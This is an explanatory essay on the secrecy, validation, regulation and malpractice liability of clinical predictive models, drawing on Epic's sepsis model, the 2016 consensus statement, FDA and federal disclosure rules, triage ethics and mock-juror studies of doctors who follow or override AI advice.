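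Law can still change how much companies keep secret, but there is a real argument for secrecy. Following Price's work, Cohen and Graver say that trade secrecy is the most effective form of intellectual property for encouraging companies to develop such models. It can also last a long time. Michael Mattioli, another law professor they quote, points to commentary that outsiders can't reverse-engineer a company's data practices as they sometimes can its software. Police departments have a further reason for secrecy, since offenders who know how a prediction works may evade it. Cohen and Graver doubt that patients could game a medical model in the same way, or would have much reason to. The case for secrecy in medicine therefore rests almost entirely on the incentive to invest.

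That incentive is a much better reason to keep a model's design secret than to keep its test results secret. A company can publish how its model performed, on which patients and by which definition of the outcome, without giving competitors the means to rebuild it. To test Epic's model, the Michigan researchers needed only its scores and the patients' records, and their hospital had both. A list of the model's inputs is still useful, though. Epic's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues name as a possible cause of its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a clinician who saw the list could have pointed out the problem before the model scored any patients.

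Cohen and Graver imagine a woman with breast cancer whose doctor recommends a radical mastectomy because an algorithm examined 10,000 variables in her record. She might find this a poor reason, but they point out that the honest alternative, that the doctor is relying on medical school, some reading and a limited number of earlier patients, may be worse. They also note that an average doctor can't explain exactly how an MRI scanner works. Doctors use scanners anyway, presumably because other people have tested them. If trust in a model can work the same way, evidence from testing matters more to doctors than the model's weights. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) supports this to some extent. It lists four things people need to know to use a model with confidence: who developed it and who uses it, its methodology, its peer review and updates, and the population it was validated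 on.

Cohen came to doubt that attaching an explanation to each prediction makes a black box acceptable. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Cohen criticized programs that explain a black box after the fact. Such a program fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first and presents the simpler model's reasons. These may not be the reasons that produced the score, and two very similar patients may get different ones. The explanation could make a doctor more confident without improving the doctor's understanding. They recommended that regulators focus on whether a model is safe and effective in use, through clinical trials if necessary, and not require explanations for every model. Their criticism does not apply to models simple enough to read directly, which remain attractive where they predict about as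 well as a black box.

### The 2016 consensus statement

The article's five authors returned to these questions in the consensus statement that they published with twelve others in 2016. It reports the views of 17 experts, whom staff of the Moore Foundation and PCCI selected. Seven came from universities, three from health care systems, three from model developers, two from private foundations and two from government agencies. The staff interviewed each of them at length, and PCCI's researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and proposed five topics, which the panel accepted unanimously. At a symposium, five subgroups each took a topic and the full panel combined their results. PCCI staff then wrote the text, and all the panelists approved it. The five recommendations are these:

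- Owners of good, de-identified data should agree on a way to share it with scientists who build and test models.
- Developers should adopt the principle of transparency and work out standards for validation with the people affected.
- Users should weigh a model's risks and benefits for individuals, organizations and society.
- The field should set up its own system of self-regulation and certification.
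- Medical and nursing schools should teach students to understand and use predictive models.

Amarasingham and colleagues are most specific about testing. They write that a single number such as the c statistic is not enough, and that users need to know how many patients a model would flag, and how many of them correctly, at different thresholds in their own setting. The two-hospital example above is a calculation of that kind. They suggest that a third party certify models before use, after testing them on different populations and with missing or wrong data, and that models have to maintain their performance to stay certified. They ask for disclosure only as far as current intellectual property protection allows.

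They prefer self-regulation as a first step because strict rules might discourage developers in a young field, although they accept that it could work alongside government regulation. How they reached this view is a reason for some caution. The process can establish only what 17 people agreed on, and the panel included no patients, even though the 2014 article wanted patients in governance from the start. A developer of such models also organized the discussion and wrote the drafts.

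Epic's model is a harder test of the recommendation. It came out two years after the consensus statement, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without the kind of certificate the panel had in mind. Researchers at one university eventually tested it on their own initiative. Voluntary certification could have caught the problem only if hospitals had refused to buy uncertified models, and they had little reason to refuse one that came with software they already owned.

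Price wanted a larger role for government. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* he argued that the Food and Drug Administration's usual approach, a demanding review before sale, suits these models poorly because they change often and their predictions may have no known biological explanation. He proposed a lighter check before sale and closer monitoring afterward. According to Cohen and Graver, he also proposed that the agency share information so that others in the health system could help oversee the models. Hospitals, insurers and outside researchers need the data to test a model, and a company that would refuse a request from a rival's consultant may have to answer one from a federal agency.

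Cohen and Graver were less hopeful about the agency, which in their view had "shown no appetite" for reviewing such software. They suggested that Medicare and Medicaid, the big federal insurance programs, could instead pay only for care that uses accredited or validated models. Nearly all American hospital systems comply with the conditions that come with federal payments, so a private certificate would become hard to avoid. This seems better than pure self-regulation, because experts in the field could still write the standards while the pressure to meet them came from outside.

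### Who checks models now?

The main legal rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the Act, some decision support software is not a medical device, and so is exempt from FDA review, if (among other conditions) the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA read the exemption narrowly and treated software as a device if it gives a risk score for a specific disease or supports an urgent decision. In January 2026 it issued more lenient guidance, under which it would not enforce the device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A black-box model that warns of an imminent cardiac arrest would still be hard to fit within the exemption, because the doctor has neither the means nor the time to review the basis for its warning.

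*SDOH Data as Health Care Data* links the growing scrutiny of health care algorithms to the exposure of biased ones and to reports that insurers used algorithms to deny care. A second federal rule deals with disclosure directly. Since January 2025, the federal office for health information technology has required developers of certified record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supply. These include its purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, how the developer checked it for fairness, and the results of any external validation. The list is close to what the 2016 panel asked for, and it lets developers keep the model's weights secret. The rule doesn't require external validation, so a developer can comply by reporting that none was done.

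In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements, arguing that they burdened developers. The proposal was part of a wider plan to cut more than half of its certification criteria. Without the requirements, hospitals would have to obtain the same facts by contract, which large hospital systems can probably do but small rural hospitals may not be able to.

The Joint Commission has taken up part of the role that Cohen and colleagues suggested for it. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up governance, check models for risk and bias, monitor them after installation and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and applies to hospitals' procedures, whereas the 2014 suggestion was to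 accredit the models themselves. One accreditor could examine a model's design and general performance once for everybody, which would spare hospitals the cost of repeating that work. Under the 2025 guidance each hospital has to do its own checking, and the hospitals with the least money are least likely to have a statistician who can do it.

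## When a model guides care, who decides and who is liable?

How much the doctor decides depends on what happens when a patient's score is high. The system might only display a warning, or it might start a transfer to intensive care that goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Cohen and colleagues leave open which design to use in their slides. Cohen later put "overrule" in scare quotes when writing about doctors and AI, because the word's meaning depends on this design. A doctor overrules the system by cancelling an automatic transfer, but hardly does so by ignoring a merely "informational" score.

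An automatic transfer could save a patient whose doctor is busy elsewhere when the patient's risk suddenly rises. But people tend to leave defaults in place. Doctors who use electronic templates correct only some wrong defaults, and they are unlikely to change those that seem unimportant. If cancelling a transfer requires a phone call and a written explanation while accepting it requires nothing, doctors may rarely use their power to override it.

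The main reason to keep that power is that a model works only from the data it receives. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes hospital staff who felt pressured to follow a tool's advice even though their patient's damaged kidneys called for the opposite. A doctor may also know that a patient does not want intensive care, or notice a change that nobody has recorded.

But if mistakes in either direction do equal harm, overriding the model helps only if doctors are right more often than the model when the two disagree. Cohen and Graver think that too much human review would lose much of the speed and accuracy that justify using the model, while too little would erode users' trust. They look to policing law for a compromise. Most legal scholars in that field think an officer may count a computer's prediction as one reason to stop somebody, but not as the only one. Cohen and Graver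 suggest that hospitals likewise set standards in advance for how doctors should use a score. In the bed example, a hospital might require a doctor to examine any patient the model ranks near the cutoff.

### Whose goals does the default serve?

A committee, rather than the treating doctor, will often choose that cutoff. In a passage that Cohen and Graver quote, Cohen and colleagues worry that an organization's default rules may reflect "financial and administrative incentives" and a wish to maximize the health of a whole population. Traditionally, one doctor cared for a patient according to that patient's interests, preferences and values. Under these default rules, they write, patients may feel that the doctor no longer exercises clinical judgment on their behalf.

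Suppose a hospital raises its cutoff for intensive care because nurses are short. The doctor sees "transfer not recommended" and passes this on as medical advice, although someone in the same condition got a bed last month. The hospital may have had a good reason for the change, since intensive care patients need nurses as well as beds. But the doctor can't explain or question that reason without knowing that the recommendation combines a forecast with a staffing decision. Software that displays the predicted risk separately from the recommendation would make this easier.

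### Two more patients live, and one dies

Suppose ten patients need intensive care on the same night and the hospital has six beds. Three will die even with a bed, and the other seven will live only if they get one. Without the model, doctors give two of the beds to patients whom intensive care can't save, so they save four. With the model, they save six, including three of those four. Two more patients live, but one dies who would have lived without the model.

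Cohen and Graver point out that anyone who calls this an overall improvement is probably relying on economists' Kaldor-Hicks criterion. Under that criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could in theory compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. The change fails the stricter Pareto test, under which nobody may end up worse off. Compensation is an especially awkward idea here because nothing the survivors could pay would compensate the patient who died.

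A better defense is that nobody knows beforehand who the loser will be. If the ten patients are equally uncertain, each has a 4 in 10 chance of surviving without the model and a 6 in 10 chance with it, so all of them have reason to want it. The argument fails if some patients can tell in advance that they are likely to lose, for instance because the model underrates people with a particular disability.

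Unaided triage must be justified too, because three patients die under it whom the model would have saved. Cohen and Graver insist that it does not earn "a pass" for being the status quo. They also ask whether saving a life should count for more if the patient is young, whether many small benefits can outweigh a large loss, and whether it matters that patients dislike a result partly "done by a computer". A developer who trains a model to maximize years of life gives more weight to saving young patients, perhaps without noticing.

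Reasonable people disagree about the answers, so it matters who decides. Cohen and Graver mention patient governance and the philosopher Norman Daniels's conditions for fair rationing. Daniels asks for public reasons that are relevant and based on evidence, a way to appeal, and a way to enforce these conditions. A patient in danger of cardiac arrest has no time to appeal, so in practice patients' representatives would have to appeal against the rule itself, before or after the emergency.

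Writing in The Incidental Economist in 2014, Bill Gardner responded to the article by separating three uses of prediction. The first is optimizing a patient's own treatment. For example, a doctor might use a model to choose between ordinary and extended-release painkillers for someone with severe arthritis. The extended-release pill is usually safer but could kill a patient who accidentally crushed it. Gardner saw almost no drawbacks to this use apart from problems of privacy and consent. The second is allocating resources, as in the bed example. The third is selecting profitable patients, as MedSeek's marketing software did, and Gardner thought nobody should be comfortable with this use.

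Gardner expected the most disagreement over using models to allocate care. People accept rationing of intensive care because the shortage is obvious, but they might object if a doctor withheld an expensive drug because a model predicted that others needed it more. Doctors are traditionally expected to advocate for their own patients, but the American College of Physicians had endorsed "parsimonious care", meaning that doctors should use resources responsibly so that they are available to all. Gardner thought that parsimonious care would need predictive analytics and that society had not yet agreed to it.

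A hospital could use the same readmission model to plan a patient's follow-up, to decide which patients get one of its few case managers, or to avoid patients who are likely to cost it money. Approving the model as accurate therefore does little to settle whether the hospital may use it for any of these purposes.

### The doctor who follows the advice

To win a malpractice suit in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. According to Peters (2024), legal scholars throughout the twentieth century believed that doctors' customs set it. Custom did not set the standard in other trades. In 1932, for example, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though most tugs did without them, because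 "a whole calling" may lag in adopting new devices.

In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) asked what malpractice law requires of doctors who can't know why a model recommends a treatment. He argued that doctors and hospitals are poorly placed to judge an algorithm's accuracy, but that the law can and should require them to check procedural quality, meaning the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has validated the model. That is a realistic demand for a hospital, but for a doctor on a night shift it probably means knowing that the hospital has made these checks.

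Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through eight cases that vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. They concluded that a doctor risks liability only by departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient. For example, a model might recommend a much higher dose of a drug than usual. A doctor who follows it is probably liable if the dose does harm, but one who gives the usual dose is probably safe from liability even if the higher dose would have cured the patient. The legally safest use of AI is therefore as a "confirmatory tool", as Ridley quotes them in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Doctors who used a model only that way would lose its benefit in the cases where it is better than they are.

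This caution makes some sense while models are poorly tested. A rule that discouraged doctors from acting solely on the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have done patients little harm. Such a rule becomes more harmful as the evidence for a model gets stronger. However, the standard can change if enough doctors adopt a practice or professional bodies recommend it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence courts, approved a new summary of medical malpractice law that gives custom less weight and allows juries to find a customary practice inadequate.

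The 2019 analysis also fits choices between treatments better than the bed example. There is usually no standard answer to which of two sick patients should get the last bed, so a doctor could defend either choice. The score may then matter in court more as a fact about the patient, like an abnormal blood test, than as a recommendation, which would make it riskier to ignore.

### The doctor who overrides, and the ignored alert

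Cohen and Graver cite case law on electronic records under which doctors can be liable for harm they would have prevented by studying the record more carefully. The record includes the risk score and the time at which the doctor dismissed it. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2014 that it is "clinically appropriate to override many computerized alerts". But they quoted a warning from the law professor Sharona Hoffman and the computer scientist Andy Podgurski that a doctor who gets used to overriding alerts may ignore a critical one, and that the record of overrides may be damaging in court.

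Published override rates for drug-interaction warnings were about 88 percent in 2002 and 95 percent in 2014. When the University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model, only about 12 percent of the alerts were right, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been correct about seven times in eight. A plaintiff's lawyer could still present those dismissals as a pattern of carelessness, and the jury would be judging a case in which the alert was right.

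The obvious defense is to write down a reason for each override. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, supports advising clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. These records would also help a hospital find out where its model goes wrong. But doctors who have to do this dozens of times a shift may start typing the same few words out of habit, just as they override alerts out of habit. Hospitals would do better to cut useless alerts first.

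Fear of liability may also lead doctors to intervene unnecessarily. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, surveyed up to 45 clinicians and interviewed eight about software that flags young people at risk of suicide. The clinicians were interested in using it but worried about legal liability, a shortage of mental health services and coercive care. A doctor who thinks a flag is a false alarm may refer the patient to a psychiatrist anyway, because an unnecessary referral is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a suicide the doctor failed to prevent.

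### What mock jurors think

Because so few cases have reached a verdict, researchers have turned to experiments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. The participants then judged the doctor's liability. Their views differed from the legal analysis of Price and colleagues, especially where the AI recommended something unusual:

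| AI recommended | Doctor | Liability according to Price and colleagues | Mock jurors in Tobia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepted | Unlikely | Favorable to the doctor |
| Standard care | Rejected | Likely | Least favorable |
| Nonstandard care | Accepted | Likely | Fairly favorable |
| Nonstandard care | Rejected | Unlikely | Second least favorable |

The participants gave doctors credit both for keeping to the standard of care and for following the AI. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave standard treatment got less protection than the law would suggest. In a real case like this, a judge might well dismiss the suit before a jury heard it.

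In a June 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how a radiologist's use of AI affects the way people judge a missed diagnosis. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. In the brain case, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

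Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong, the share fell from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until they are told it makes mistakes. Doctors and hospitals therefore have a selfish reason to want test results published, because a doctor who overrode a model with many false alarms can show the jury how many there were.

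Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study that the same group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) found against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) for the one who read it twice.

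The second radiologist had looked twice and had formed an independent opinion first, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced people's judgments. It does show that the procedure affects blame even when the patient suffers the same harm. The remedy would be hard to apply in intensive care. A doctor can read a scan before opening the AI's report, but nobody can assess a thousand patients by hand before looking at their scores, and the model was meant to spare doctors that work.

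All these participants decided alone, from a short written story, without hearing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice cases settle, though lawyers negotiate based on what a jury might do. Because many countries don't use lay juries, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. They too report that following AI advice can reduce it. The experiments suggest that malpractice law may lead doctors to follow AI too readily, rather than ignore it as some fear, because a doctor's mistake looks worse if the doctor rejected a model's advice than if the doctor followed it.

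### Hospitals and developers

A hospital is vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees, who usually include nurses and some doctors. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient may still be able to sue the hospital over a contractor's mistake if the hospital presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably believed it.

Hospitals also owe patients direct duties, such as providing equipment that works and checking doctors' credentials. Price, whom Cohen and Graver quote, compares choosing an algorithm to checking a doctor's credentials. A hospital can't guarantee every decision its doctors make, but it can make sure the doctors it admits to its staff are competent, and it could take similar care over the models it installs. Courts are less likely to require a hospital to supervise each recommendation as the model makes it.

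A hypothetical case in NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* shows why the hospital's part matters. A tool scans patients' records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. Before the hospital bought it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift with a simpler, less accurate calculator. The tool raises no alert for Mr. Park, a surgical patient with unusual baseline vital signs, and he develops sepsis. His nurse had no alert to override. If anyone was careless, it may have been the people who dropped the old screening without asking which patients the new tool would miss.

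The hospital is also the most likely defendant when somebody uses a model for a purpose its makers never intended. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem in their slides, comparing it to the "off label" use of drugs. A doctor who prescribes a drug off label makes that choice for a particular patient, and may have good evidence for it. With a model, the hospital often makes the choice. For example, a hospital might rank people for intensive care beds using a score that a developer built to identify patients who might want to discuss end-of-life care. The doctor who sees the ranking may not know where it came from. The developer could point to its instructions in its defense, unless its salespeople had encouraged the new use. Any published list of uses to avoid would strengthen the case against the hospital.

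Patients have found it hard to sue developers. Courts have mostly treated health care software as a service that supports a doctor's decision, so they have been slow to apply product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. When a product reaches the patient through a doctor, its maker often has a duty to warn only the doctor. Federal law also shields devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). But very few AI devices have gone through that review. Most reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to an older device, and that route gives much less protection under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996).

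A hospital and its supplier can agree by contract, before anyone sues, which of them will pay (Medical Economics, 2025). Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Buyers can take this promise as some evidence that the company doesn't expect many mistakes, since covering them would be expensive. A small hospital that buys from a dominant supplier may have to accept liability itself.

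In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. They argue that existing doctrines create poor incentives because AI is complex and opaque and performs differently from place to place. A hospital is best placed to discover that a model works badly on its own patients, and a patient would no longer have to work out whether the doctor, the nurse or the purchasing committee was at fault. Price and Cohen add that hospitals must have access to the information they need, because otherwise they would be paying for faults in software they could not examine.

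### What courts and legislatures had decided by late 2026

No reported American court decision appears to have settled how the use of AI changes a doctor's standard of care. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law in 2019. In October 2025, Medical Economics reported the view of Sara Gerke, one of Price's co-authors, that doctors and hospitals still bear the liability. In focus groups that Gerke's team held with 18 American and European surgeons, most accepted that they remained responsible. They did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become so. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

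Legislatures have mostly required that a human stay responsible. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2026, it has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A hospital can still argue that it was careful or that someone else was to blame. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and AJMC (2026) cites that law in its guide to malpractice risk.

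The European Union has done more to change developers' liability. Its new product liability directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients will still have to prove a defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence involving AI, so each country still largely sets its own rules on careless doctors and hospitals.
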